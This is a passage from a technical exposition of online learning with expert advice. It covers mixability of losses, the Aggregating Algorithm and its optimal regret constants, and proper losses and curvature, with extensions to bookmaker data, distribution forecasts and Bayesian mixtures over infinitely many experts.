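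### The geometry of mixability

With two possible outcomes, each prediction corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are its losses under outcomes 0 and 1. Under the square loss, these points form a curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0). A superprediction is any pair of losses that some prediction matches or beats under both outcomes, so it lies on the curve or above and to the right of it. The learner can meet a pair of limits on its losses exactly when that pair is a superprediction.

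Replacing each coordinate x by exp(−ηx) turns a loss of 0 into 1 and moves large losses close to 0, so the superpredictions now lie below and to the left of the curve. In these coordinates, the mixture loss is the weighted average of the experts' points. In the worked example, the two experts are at (1, 0.135) and (0.135, 1), and their average, with shares 0.9 and 0.1, is (0.914, 0.222). The prediction 0.146 is at (0.958, 0.233), which is larger than the average in both coordinates and so better under both outcomes. The prediction 0.1 is at (0.980, 0.198), which is smaller than the average in the second coordinate.

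The second step of the algorithm therefore always succeeds if the transformed set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) defines a loss as η-mixable if the image of its superprediction set under exp(−ηx) is convex. The same holds for more outcomes, with one coordinate for each.

For the square loss, a short calculation shows where the limit η = 2 comes from. At the point for prediction p, the transformed curve slopes downwards with steepness

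((1 − p)/p) × exp(η(2p − 1)).

The set below the curve is convex if the curve bulges outwards, meaning that it gets less steep as p goes from 0 to 1 and the point moves from the right-hand end to the top. The logarithm of the steepness changes at the rate 2η − 1/(p(1 − p)). The smallest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4, at p = 1/2, so this rate is never positive if and only if η ≤ 2. At any higher η the curve has a dent around p = 1/2, and two experts whose predictions lie on either side of the dent can produce limits that no prediction meets. Haussler and colleagues use a similar calculation to derive a formula for the constant for general losses with two outcomes.

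The absolute loss is not mixable for any η. A prediction's losses x and y on the two outcomes satisfy x + y = 1, so the product of the new coordinates, exp(−ηx) and exp(−ηy), is always exp(−η). The predictions therefore lie on a hyperbola, which bends towards the origin however small η is. The average of any two distinct points on it lies on the side away from the origin, where the losses are too small for any prediction to match on both outcomes.

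### No algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant

A loss that is mixable at one rate is mixable at every lower rate. Let η* be the highest rate at which a given loss is mixable. The Aggregating Algorithm run at η* guarantees regret of at most (ln N)/η*, and no other method can guarantee a smaller bound.

According to Vovk and Zhdanov, Vovk proved that the bound ln N/η holds for any number of experts if the transformed set is convex, and that convexity is necessary as the number of experts grows without limit. Both results are in the 1998 journal version of *A Game of Prediction with Expert Advice* (1995). Chris Watkins then proved that convexity is necessary for every fixed number of experts from two upwards. Under mild conditions, such as continuity of the loss, the smallest constant regret bound that a learner can guarantee against N experts is exactly ln N/η*. If the loss is not mixable,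 the learner cannot guarantee constant regret, even against two experts.

For the square loss, a construction that follows the lower-bound proof of Haussler and colleagues shows why large panels of experts force this much regret. Each outcome is a fair coin toss, and in each round every expert predicts either ½ + h or ½ − h at random. The learner's expected loss is at least ¼ per round, whatever it predicts. An expert's loss is ¼ + h² − h when its prediction leans towards the outcome and ¼ + h² + h when it leans away.

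After T rounds, a typical expert is worse than the constant prediction ½ by Th². When N and T are large, however, the luckiest expert has beaten the typical one by about h√(2T ln N). The luckiest expert's advantage over the learner is then about

h√(2T ln N) − Th²,

and the opponent maximises this by choosing h = √(ln N/(2T)). The result is ½ ln N, the same as the Aggregating Algorithm's bound.

With 16 experts, luck has less effect than this approximation suggests, and the construction forces a regret of only about 0.78, compared with a guarantee of 1.39. Watkins's argument closes the gap by extending a guarantee for a few experts to many. Suppose that some learner could guarantee a regret of at most a against N experts, where a is less than ln N/η*. We can divide N² experts into N groups of N, run one copy of the learner in each group, and run another copy that treats the N group learners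 as its experts. Each layer adds at most a, so the final learner's regret against all N² experts is at most 2a. With m layers, the regret against Nᵐ experts is at most ma.

For example, the square-loss bound for two experts is ½ ln 2, about 0.347. If a learner could guarantee 0.3 instead, 20 layers of it would guarantee a regret of 6.0 against 1,048,576 experts, compared with the Aggregating Algorithm's bound of 6.93. The ratio between the two guarantees would stay the same as more layers were added and the panel grew without limit, but Vovk's result for large panels rules out such an improvement.

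### Losses that are not mixable

When no prediction meets the limits, the learner can relax them by a factor c and look for a p with ℓ(p, y) ≤ c G(y) for every y. Vovk defines c(η) as the smallest factor that always works. The telescoping argument goes through as before and gives

learner's total loss ≤ c(η) L* + (c(η)/η) ln N.

A loss is η-mixable exactly when c(η) = 1. Otherwise the learner's loss can exceed the best expert's by a percentage of the best expert's loss, plus the constant.

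The weighted majority algorithm is one case of this. If the learner must answer yes or no and each mistake has a loss of 1, the hardest situation is an even split of the weight between the two answers. Both limits then equal (1/η) ln(2/(1 + exp(−η))), and the learner loses 1 under one of the outcomes, so c(η) is 1 divided by this limit. Writing β for exp(−η) turns the bound into the mistake bound of the previous section. For the absolute loss the learner can predict ½ in that situation and lose only ½ either way, which halves c(η). With 16 experts and L* = 100, the absolute-loss bounds are:

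| η | c(η) | c(η)/η | Bound on learner's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.026 | 10.26 | 131 |
| 0.33 | 1.089 | 3.30 | 118 |
| 1.00 | 1.316 | 1.32 | 135 |

A low learning rate η brings the factor c(η) close to 1 but makes the constant larger. Under the absolute loss, c(η) is about 1 + η/4 for small η, so a learner that knows the best expert's loss L* can tune η to get a regret of about √(L* ln N), plus lower-order terms. This regret grows with L*, as it must for a loss that is not mixable.

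No other method offers a better trade-off between c and a. Kalnishkan explains Vovk's proof, which sets up a game between the learner and the environment. The environment first chooses the number of experts N, and then generates their predictions and the outcomes. It wins if the learner's total loss ever exceeds c × (some expert's loss) + a ln N. If the learner has a winning strategy for a pair (c, a), then for some η the Aggregating Algorithm achieves a pair in which neither number is larger.

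Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2007), in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, instead keep the factor at 1 and let the additive term grow with T. Their Weak Aggregating Algorithm replaces the mixture loss with the weighted average of the experts' losses, Σ qᵢ ℓ(fᵢ, y), which sets a looser limit on the learner's loss for each outcome y. The learner can always meet these limits if the superprediction set itself is convex, without the exponential transformation. When the loss is convex in the prediction, the weighted average of the experts' predictions meets them.

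The looser limits add to the regret bound in every round. If losses lie between 0 and L, the ordinary average exceeds the mixture loss by at most ηL²/2. The Weak Aggregating Algorithm therefore lowers its learning rate in proportion to 1/√t, so that these excesses sum to order √T. Its regret is at most 2L√(T ln N), which is 333 with 16 experts, 10,000 rounds and losses up to 1. The bound of 167 for the exponentially weighted forecaster with a falling rate is smaller, but it requires the loss to be convex in the prediction. The Weak Aggregating Algorithm needs only a convex superprediction set, so it does not depend on how the predictions are labelled.

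Some such condition is necessary. Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove that if the finite part of the superprediction set is not convex, two experts and a suitable sequence of outcomes can force any deterministic learner's regret to grow in proportion to T. Yes-or-no prediction is an example, because the learner can choose only the points (0, 1) and (1, 0). Choosing an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, makes the points between them available as expected losses and restores the √T bound for the expected loss.

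Unbounded losses need more care because a single expert with an enormous loss, however small its share, can push the ordinary average far above the other experts' losses. The mixture loss, by contrast, never exceeds any expert's loss by more than ln(1/qᵢ)/η. Kalnishkan and Vyugin deal with the problem in the ordinary average by replacing extreme predictions with slightly worse ones whose losses are bounded, and raising the cut-off in stages. The regret then grows more slowly than T, though not necessarily as slowly as √T. One loss that needs this treatment has predictions at the points (x, 1/x) for all positive x. Its superprediction set is convex, but the curve is too flat at its two ends for the loss to be mixable unless they are cut off.

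### Defensive forecasting

Chernov and colleagues reach the same constant by another route, called defensive forecasting. Consider the quantity

K(t) = average over the experts of exp(η × (learner's total loss − expert's total loss)).

K starts at 1. If the learner keeps it from rising, each of the N terms stays at or below N, and taking logarithms gives a regret of at most ln N/η. Keeping K from rising is equivalent to satisfying ℓ(p, y) ≤ G(y) for every outcome y. The Aggregating Algorithm does this with a substitution function, whereas defensive forecasting uses a continuity argument.

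Suppose that the learner's forecast p is the true probability of outcome 1. Under the square loss with η ≤ 2, the expected value of K after the round is then no higher than its current value. A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale. An example is the capital of a gambler who bets at fair or unfavourable odds. To prove the property for K, let an expert's prediction differ from p by x. The expert's expected square loss is then higher than the learner's by x², which on its own would multiply the expert's term in K by exp(−ηx²). Random variation in the outcome increases the term's expected value, by a factor of at most exp(η²x²/2) according to Hoeffding's lemma. The product of these two factors is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 2.

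Since p may not be the true probability, the learner must choose it so that neither outcome raises K. At p = 0, outcome 0 has probability 1, so it cannot raise K. If outcome 1 would not raise K either, the learner can announce 0. The same reasoning applies to p = 1 with the outcomes exchanged. Otherwise, outcome 1 would raise K at p = 0 and outcome 0 would raise it at p = 1. As p moves continuously from 0 to 1, it must then pass a value at which both outcomes change K by the same amount. The expected change there is not positive, so neither outcome raises K, and the learner announces that value.

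For the two experts in the worked example, this value is 0.146, the same as the substitution function's prediction. Chernov and colleagues use a lemma by Leonid Levin to extend the argument to any finite number of outcomes, and show that the two methods give the same guarantees wherever both apply. They also consider experts whose advice depends on what the learner is about to predict, such as one who always forecasts slightly more rain than the learner. If the dependence is continuous, defensive forecasting works almost unchanged, while the Aggregating Algorithm needs a fixed-point theorem to find its prediction.

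## Which losses are mixable, and how large is the constant?

The logarithmic, square and Brier losses are mixable, and the absolute, hinge and 0-1 losses are not. For a mixable loss, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee against N experts is ln N/η*, where η* is the highest learning rate at which the loss is mixable. The table gives η* for common losses, most of them from Korotin and colleagues' list. The fourth column gives the highest learning rate at which the loss is exp-concave, and at that rate plain weighted averaging also has constant regret.

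| Loss | Forecast and outcome | η* | Highest rate for plain averaging | Best regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | probabilities for a finite set of outcomes | 1 | 1 | ln N |
| Square, binary | a number from 0 to 1; outcome 0 or 1 | 2 | 1/2 | ½ ln N |
| Square, interval | two numbers in an interval of length r | 2/r² | 1/(2r²) | (r²/2) ln N |
| Brier | probabilities for a finite set of outcomes | 1 | 1/4 | ln N |
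| Continuous ranked probability score | a distribution on an interval of length r; a number in it | 2/r | 1/(2r) | (r/2) ln N |
| Absolute, hinge, 0-1 | various | none | none | no constant bound |

These constants depend on how the loss is scaled. As V'yugin and Trunov (2019) note in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, multiplying a loss by c divides its mixability rate by c. With two outcomes, the Brier loss is twice the square loss, so its η* is 1 instead of 2, and the regret bound doubles along with the losses.

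### Why some losses are not mixable

As the previous section showed, the absolute loss is not mixable because a prediction's losses on outcomes 0 and 1 always add up to 1, while the limits set by experts who disagree add up to less. For example, at η = 0.1, two equally weighted experts who predict 0 and 1 limit the loss to about 0.4875 on each outcome, for a total of about 0.975.

The hinge loss, often used to train classifiers, fails for the same reason. The outcome y is −1 or 1, the prediction v can be any number, and the loss is max(0, 1 − yv). The two possible losses add up to exactly 2 when v is between −1 and 1, and to more than 2 otherwise. Two experts who predict −1 and 1 with equal shares therefore produce limits that no single prediction can meet. Under the 0-1 loss, the learner must name an outcome and loses 1 for each mistake, so the two possible losses again add up to 1.

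Under all three losses, if a fair coin decides the outcome, the two opposite predictions tie for the smallest possible expected loss, although their losses differ on each outcome. In *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss*, van Erven, Reid and Williamson (2012) use an argument that rules out such ties for mixable losses. On every outcome where the losses of two tied predictions differ, their mixture loss is lower than their average loss. Mixability requires a single prediction whose loss is at most the mixture loss on every outcome, so its expected loss would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

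### Proper losses and the curvature formula

A loss for probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability minimises the expected loss by stating it. If the probability of rain is p and the forecast is q, the expected square loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest at q = p, so the square loss is proper. The absolute loss is not. When the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.3.

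The Bayes risk B(p) is the smallest expected loss that any forecast can achieve when the true probability is p. For the square loss it is p(1 − p), as the equation above shows. For the logarithmic loss it is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). van Erven and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently smooth proper loss with two outcomes,

η* = the smallest value, over all p between 0 and 1, of B″log(p) / B″(p),

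where Blog is the Bayes risk of the logarithmic loss and the two dashes mark second derivatives. The second derivative is −1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic loss and −2 for the square loss, so the ratio for the square loss is 1/(2p(1 − p)). This is about 50.5 at p = 0.99 and 5.6 at p = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 2 at p = 1/2.

The formula follows from the convexity criterion of the previous section, by which the exponentially transformed loss curve must get less steep as p rises. Let ℓ₁(p) be the loss of forecast p if the event happens and ℓ₀(p) its loss otherwise. Since p minimises the expected loss when it is the true probability,

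p ℓ₁′(p) + (1 − p) ℓ₀′(p) = 0.

It follows that B′(p) = ℓ₁(p) − ℓ₀(p), and that the transformed curve has steepness

((1 − p)/p) × exp(−ηB′(p)).

The logarithm of (1 − p)/p is B′log(p), so the logarithm of the steepness is B′log(p) − ηB′(p). Since B″log and B″ are both negative, this difference is nonincreasing in p if and only if η ≤ B″log(p)/B″(p) for every p.

A loss can be proper and smooth without being mixable. An example is the loss from the previous section whose predictions lie at the points (x, 1/x) for all positive x. It becomes proper if forecast p corresponds to x = √(p/(1 − p)), and its Bayes risk is then 2√(p(1 − p)). The ratio in the formula is also 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 1/2 but falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so η* is 0. If all forecasts must stay between 1% and 99%, η* rises to about 0.2.

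For the absolute loss, the Bayes risk is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and for the hinge loss it is twice that. Both have a corner at p = 1/2, where the curvature is in effect infinite and the ratio zero. Mhammedi and Williamson (2018) prove in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* that a loss whose Bayes risk has a corner cannot be mixable. They also show that every loss has the same Bayes risk as some proper loss. When the Bayes risk is smooth, this proper loss is almost a relabelling of the original, and relabelling does not affect mixability, so the curvature formula extends to many losses that are not proper.

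The formula can also be used to compare losses regardless of their units. van Erven and colleagues rescale each loss so that a certain and correct forecast has loss 0 and the maximum Bayes risk is 1. For two outcomes, the logarithmic loss then has η* = ln 2, about 0.69, and no other proper loss that meets their conditions has a higher value. The square loss has η* = 0.5. For n outcomes, the logarithmic loss again has the highest value, ln n, and the Brier loss has 1 − 1/n.

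### A geometric version

A strongly curved Bayes risk makes η* small. This is consistent with the earlier finding that curvature in the loss makes constant regret possible, because the two curvatures are inversely related. Where the curve of possible losses is nearly straight, a small change in p moves the best forecast a long way along it, so the Bayes risk bends sharply. A completely straight stretch, like that of the absolute loss, produces a corner in the Bayes risk.

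Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson (2023) work directly with the loss curve in *The Geometry of Mixability*. For any proper loss, the forecast p determines the direction perpendicular to the curve at that forecast. The curves of two proper losses are therefore parallel at the same forecast, so their curvatures can be compared there. At p = 1/2, the radius of curvature is 1.41 for the logarithmic loss and 0.71 for the square loss. Doubling the square loss makes the radii equal, in agreement with η* = 2.

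Under their general criterion, a loss is η-mixable if and only if the superprediction set of η times the loss "slides freely" inside that of the logarithmic loss. That is, for every point on the boundary of the outer set, the inner set can be shifted without rotation so that it touches that point and stays inside. Similarly, a ball can touch every point of a bowl's inner surface only if the bowl nowhere bends more sharply than the ball. The criterion holds for any finite number of outcomes.

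### More than two outcomes and the Brier loss

With more than two outcomes, p is a list of probabilities that can change in many directions. Van Erven and colleagues show that a proper loss meeting their smoothness conditions is η-mixable exactly when ηB − B_log is a convex function of p. Equivalently, the ratio of second derivatives must be at least η at every p and in every direction. The average of two η-mixable losses of this kind is therefore also η-mixable. For example, the average of the logarithmic and Brier losses still has a regret bound of ln N.

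The Bayes risk of the Brier loss is 1 − Σ pᵢ². If the probabilities change in direction v, whose components must add up to zero, the ratio of second derivatives is

Σ (vᵢ²/pᵢ) / (2 Σ vᵢ²).

The ratio is 1 when two outcomes have probability 1/2 each and v moves probability from one to the other. To see that it cannot be smaller, let s be the sum of the positive components of v, so the negative ones sum to −s, and let P be the total probability of the outcomes with positive components. Then Σ vᵢ² is at most 2s². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ vᵢ²/pᵢ is at least s²/P + s²/(1 − P), which is at least 4s². The ratio is therefore at least 1, and η* = 1 for any number of outcomes.

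Vovk and Zhdanov had already found this value by a longer geometric proof. They proved that the Aggregating Algorithm's regret under the Brier loss is at most ln N at all times, and that no learner can guarantee less. They also give a substitution function for any number of outcomes. Given the mixture losses G(y), the learner finds the number s for which the positive parts of s − G(y) sum to 2, then assigns each outcome y half of its positive part as its probability.

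For example, suppose two bookmakers have equal shares and give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 to a home win, a draw and an away win. With η = 1 the limits are:

| Outcome | Limit | Loss of plain average (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Loss of Aggregating Algorithm (0.405, 0.274, 0.321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.531 |
| Draw | 0.819 | 0.740 | 0.794 |
| Away win | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.701 |

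The plain average's loss exceeds the limit if the away team wins. The substitution function moves some probability away from the draw, whose limit is high, and leaves a margin of 0.025 for every outcome.

### The bookmaker experiments

Vovk and Zhdanov tested this rule on the football and tennis matches from earlier sections. The guarantee is ln 8, about 2.08, against the eight football bookmakers and ln 4, about 1.39, against the four tennis bookmakers.

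Bookmakers publish odds, which have to be converted into probabilities. If a winning bet pays four times the stake, the implied probability is 1/4, but a bookmaker's implied probabilities usually add up to more than 1 because the odds include a profit margin. Vovk and Zhdanov followed a proposal by Victor Khutsishvili and raised each implied probability to the same power, chosen so that the results added up to 1. This gave every bookmaker a lower total loss than dividing by the sum did. For three of the eight football bookmakers, the reduction was greater than ln 8, the guaranteed limit on the algorithm's regret.

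Their plots show the difference between each bookmaker's total loss and the algorithm's after every match. Different bookmakers lead at different times, but the algorithm's total stays close to the leader's. The table gives the largest lead that any bookmaker held over the algorithm, and over weighted averaging at the two learning rates compared in the previous section.

| Method | Football: largest lead | Football: guarantee | Tennis: largest lead | Tennis: guarantee |
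|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Algorithm, η = 1 | 1.23 | 2.08 | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| Weighted average, rate with the best published bound | 1.41 | 11.09 | 2.06 | 5.55 |
| Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.23 | none | 1.12 | none |

The published bounds for weighted averaging are much too loose on these data. Minimising them would give a learning rate of 3/16 for football and 1/4 for tennis, far below the rates that worked best.

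The Weak Aggregating Algorithm, which does not exploit the curvature of the loss, did clearly worse than weighted averaging with η = 1. On the tennis data, its largest deficit stayed below ln 4 only for a narrow range of settings. The Hedge algorithm, which follows one expert at random with probabilities based on past losses, exceeded the Aggregating Algorithm's bound at every setting. It did best at or near the setting that always follows the current leader, the expert with the smallest total loss so far. Following the leader exceeded the bound slightly on the football data and by a lot on the tennis data.

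Vovk and Zhdanov also tried an unweighted average and the Bayesian mixture, which is optimal for the logarithmic loss but not for the Brier loss. These two methods and leader-copying each failed badly on some natural part of the data, though none was consistently bad.

The football bookmakers' total losses ranged from about 5,586 to 5,597, so a forecaster who followed the worst bookmaker throughout would have had a total loss only 11 higher than one who followed the best. A forecaster who gave each result a probability of one third would have lost about 5,999. The experiments support the guarantee as a protection against falling behind, but they don't show how much aggregation gains when the experts differ more.

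### Replacing the entropy behind the weights

The mixture loss reflects the same trade-off as the exponential weights, between low loss and distance from the current shares. For outcome y and current shares q, it is the smallest value, over all possible new shares q′, of

Σ q′ᵢ ℓ(fᵢ, y) + (1/η) × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of q′ from q).

In the next round, the Aggregating Algorithm uses the shares that achieve this minimum. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the gap at q′ between the negative Shannon entropy, S(q) = Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, and its tangent at q. Any other convex function Φ of the shares, also called an entropy in this literature, generates a divergence in the same way.

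*Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* replaces S/η with such a function Φ and calls a loss Φ-mixable if a single prediction can always meet the resulting limits. The regret against expert i is still at most a constant, the divergence from the starting shares to the shares that give expert i all the weight. The proof works because adding the same amount to every expert's loss raises the limit by exactly that amount, so the terms still cancel when summed over rounds, even without logarithms or exponentials.

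The regret bound for another entropy Φ applies only if the loss is Φ-mixable. For Φ(q) = Σ qᵢ², the divergence is squared Euclidean distance, and with equal starting shares the bound would be 1 − 1/N. This appears better than ln N because it stays below 1 for any number of experts, whereas ln N grows without limit. Mhammedi and Williamson showed that, under smoothness conditions, a loss is Φ-mixable if and only if η*Φ − S is convex.

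This condition requires Φ to curve at least 1/η* times as strongly as S everywhere. The curvature of S with respect to the share qᵢ is 1/qᵢ, which grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The curvature of Σ qᵢ² is constant, so no multiple of Σ qᵢ² curves strongly enough near zero, and no smooth loss is mixable with it.

The entropy −2 Σ √qᵢ does curve enough near zero. For the logarithmic loss, the learner must multiply it by √2 to satisfy the condition, which gives a regret bound of 2√2 (√N − 1) for N experts. With 16 experts, this is about 8.5, compared with 2.8 for Shannon entropy. With 1,000 experts, the bounds are about 87 and 6.9.

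No permitted Φ gives a better guarantee than Shannon entropy. The divergence of a convex function is never negative, so if η*Φ − S is convex, the divergence of Φ is at least 1/η* times that of S. Some expert always starts with a share of 1/N or less, so its Kullback–Leibler term is at least ln N. The guarantee with any permitted Φ is therefore at least ln N/η*. Mhammedi and Williamson thereby refuted an earlier conjecture that each loss has its own best entropy. They also showed that a loss that is not mixable in the ordinary sense, such as the absolute loss, is not Φ-mixable for any Φ.

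An algorithm can still do better than the worst-case guarantee on favourable data. Mhammedi and Williamson add a correction to the weight updates that helps experts with poor average records, on the assumption that the eventual best expert may do badly for a while. In a simulation with the Brier loss, one expert always gave the true outcome a probability of 1/2. The other gave it 1/4 for the first 50 rounds and 3/4 from then on. The modified algorithm's total loss was about 5 lower than the best expert's, while the ordinary algorithm's was about ln 2 higher. The correction can also lead to large regret. To limit this, the learner can treat the two algorithms as experts and merge them with another copy of the Aggregating Algorithm, which keeps its loss within ln 2/η* of the ordinary version's or better.

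### Adding up losses differently

A different generalisation changes how the learner combines its losses over the rounds. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation*, start from four requirements. The total must vary continuously with each loss, rise when any loss rises, not depend on how one groups the rounds, and be zero when all losses are zero. They prove that every such total has the form

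u⁻¹(u(x₁) + ... + u(x_T)),

where x₁, ..., x_T are the losses and u is a continuous increasing function with u(0) = 0. The ordinary sum has u(x) = x. With u(x) = x² the total is the square root of the sum of squares, which gives large losses extra influence. In general, a convex u expresses aversion to large losses and a concave u tolerance of them. Discounted totals, which count older losses less, violate the grouping requirement.

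If u(loss) is mixable, the learner can run the Aggregating Algorithm on u(loss) instead of the loss. In each round, the algorithm then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η u(loss)), using that expert's loss. With u(x) = x², the square root of the learner's summed squared losses is at most √(L² + ln N/η), where L is the same quantity for the best expert.

The guarantee available for a loss depends on how the losses are totalled across rounds, as the absolute loss shows. Its square is the square loss, which is mixable up to η = 2 for binary outcomes. Suppose the total is the square root of the sum of squared errors, and the best of 16 experts has a total of 10. The learner's total is then at most about 10.07. No comparable guarantee exists for the plain sum of absolute errors. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues argue on similar grounds that the logarithmic loss has a special role in the theory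 of mixability because losses are conventionally added up.

### Forecasting a whole distribution

Meteorologists often forecast a full probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. The continuous ranked probability score is a loss for such forecasts. Let F(u) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most u. The loss is the integral over u of (F(u) − 1)² where u is at or above the outcome, and of F(u)² where u is below it. At each threshold u, the integrand is the binary square loss for predicting whether the temperature will be at most u.

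The learner can therefore apply the substitution function for the binary square loss at each threshold separately. V'yugin and Trunov show that this gives a regret of at most (r/2) ln N when all outcomes lie in an interval of length r. Korotin and colleagues prove more generally that averaging an η-mixable loss over thresholds, places or times leaves it η-mixable. The constant cannot be improved, because the problem reduces to the binary square loss multiplied by r when the only outcomes are the two ends of the interval and each expert's F is constant between them.

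When a forecaster names a single number x with certainty, the score is the absolute error |x − y|. The score is still mixable because the learner may reply with a spread-out distribution. If one expert names 0 and another names 1, the learner can give each number probability 1/2 and score 1/4 whichever expert is right. A learner that had to name a single number would have an absolute error of at least 1/2 on one of the two outcomes.

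Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, use the score to combine weather models, none of which is best at all places and times. They train a neural network on forecasts from 2019 to 2022 to merge the models, then add this network as another expert. Their learner competes with the best fixed mixture of the experts, a harder standard than the best single expert. A mixture can beat both of its members because the score of an equal mixture of two forecasts is the average of their scores minus a quarter of the integrated squared difference between them.

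To meet this standard, the algorithm spreads its initial weight evenly over all possible mixtures and updates each one exponentially. With exact calculation, its regret over T rounds is at most

(r(N − 1)/2) ln T + C,

where C does not depend on T. In practice the algorithm approximates the calculation with a random sample of mixtures.

The harder standard makes the guarantee much weaker. With five experts, a temperature range of 40 degrees and 730 daily forecasts, the first term is about 527 degrees, or 0.72 per forecast. The bound against the best single expert is about 32 degrees in total, or 0.04 per forecast. Dhanuka and colleagues report improvements over existing methods in tests on temperatures over India in 2024 and 2025.

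## How does the algorithm compete with infinitely many predictors?

The Aggregating Algorithm can compete with infinitely many experts if the learner spreads the starting weight over them using a prior distribution. The regret bound then depends on how much of that weight lies near the best expert. For experts described by d numbers, the bound typically grows in proportion to d ln T, where T is the number of rounds.

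### From a list of experts to a prior

The bound ln N/η is useless when N is infinite, as it is for many natural sets of predictors. A linear rule that predicts temperature from ten measurements, for example, has ten coefficients, and each can be any real number. Write θ for such a list of parameters and treat every value of θ as an expert. In place of equal starting weights, the learner chooses a prior P, which is a probability density over θ. After t rounds the weight at θ is P(θ) exp(−ηLₜ(θ)), where Lₜ(θ) is that expert's total loss so far, and the sums in the algorithm become integrals. The telescoping argument still works, so for a mixable loss the learner's total loss is at most

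−(1/η) ln ∫ P(θ) exp(−ηL_T(θ)) dθ.

With a finite panel, the next step of the proof kept only the best expert's term. Under a density a single θ has probability zero, so that step gives nothing. But experts close to the best one do nearly as well, and together they have positive weight. The remedy is to compare the learner with a distribution Q over experts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is

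KL(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(θ) ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) dθ.

It is zero when Q equals P and large when Q puts weight where P puts little. Multiplying and dividing the integrand above by Q(θ) turns the integral into the average, under Q, of exp(−ηL_T(θ) − ln(Q(θ)/P(θ))). By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the exponential of the average exponent. Taking logarithms and dividing by −η gives

learner's total loss ≤ (average of L_T(θ) under Q) + KL(Q‖P)/η.

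The bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner never has to choose one. Kakade and Ng prove it for the logarithmic loss with η = 1 in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*. They show that the two sides differ by exactly the divergence of Q from the final weights, so the bound is an equality when Q equals those weights.

For a finite panel of N experts, if P gives each expert probability 1/N and Q puts all its probability on one, the divergence is ln N, which gives the earlier bound. If Q instead splits its probability equally among k experts, the divergence is ln(N/k). With 1,000 experts of whom 100 do equally well, the regret is at most 2.3/η instead of 6.9/η.

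The same idea explains why regret grows with ln T. Suppose P is uniform on a d-dimensional unit cube and the total loss is smooth around its minimum. Moving every parameter by ε from the minimum then adds order ε² to the loss per round, so with ε = 1/√T the total extra loss stays bounded as T grows. A cube of side ε has prior probability εᵈ, so its divergence is d ln(1/ε), or (d/2) ln T. The regret is therefore about (d ln T)/(2η). For the logarithmic loss, this is the best possible growth. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) proves that, for smooth families with d parameters, any learner's guaranteed regret must eventually reach (d/2) ln(T/2π) plus a constant that depends on the family.

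### Coin flips

Suppose that the outcomes are heads or tails, the loss is logarithmic, and expert θ gives heads the probability θ in every round. The best expert in hindsight is the one whose θ equals the observed share of heads. With a uniform prior on θ, the mixture's forecast after k heads in t tosses is (k + 1)/(t + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. The Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture instead uses a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is higher near 0 and 1. Its forecast is

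(k + ½)/(t + 1).

After three heads in four tosses, for example, it gives heads a probability of 0.7. The regret of either mixture depends only on the total number of heads, and for T = 10,000 it comes to:

| Sequence | Uniform prior | Krichevsky–Trofimov prior |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 9.21 | 5.18 |
| Half heads | 4.38 | 4.83 |

The uniform prior does badly on the one-sided sequence because the experts that predict it well occupy a very short interval. When all tosses are heads, an expert with θ = 0.999 has a total loss of 10, so only values within about 1/T of 1 predict well. When the best θ is in the middle of the range, values within about 1/√T of it do well.

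*Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) gives the worst-case regret as ln T for the uniform prior and ½ ln T for the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior, up to lower-order terms. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) gives an exact formula for the Krichevsky–Trofimov worst case, which is very close to ½ ln(πT) for two outcomes. With two outcomes, every learner has a worst-case regret of at least about ½ ln(πT/2), or 4.83 in this example, so none can improve on the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture's guarantee by much more than 0.35.

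*Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) explains that this prior is an instance of the Jeffreys prior, a general construction based on the Fisher information. It puts more weight where a small change in θ has a larger effect on the probabilities of the data.

### Linear regression

In online linear regression, the learner sees a list of d numbers xₜ in each round and predicts an outcome yₜ between −Y and Y. Expert θ predicts the weighted sum θ·xₜ. The loss is the square loss, which is mixable here up to η = 1/(2Y²). The prior is a Gaussian with density proportional to exp(−ηλ|θ|²), where |θ| is the length of θ and a larger λ favours smaller coefficients.

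To find the limit G(y) for a possible outcome y, the learner integrates exp(−η × S(θ)) over all θ, where

S(θ) = λ|θ|² + Σ (yₛ − θ·xₛ)² + (y − θ·xₜ)²

and the sum runs over past rounds. S is quadratic in θ, so the integral depends on y only through the minimum of S. The limit G(y) is therefore that minimum plus a constant, and the substitution rule p = (G(−Y) − G(Y))/(4Y) gives

pₜ = bᵀA⁻¹xₜ, with b = Σ yₛxₛ over past rounds and A = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ over past rounds and the current one.

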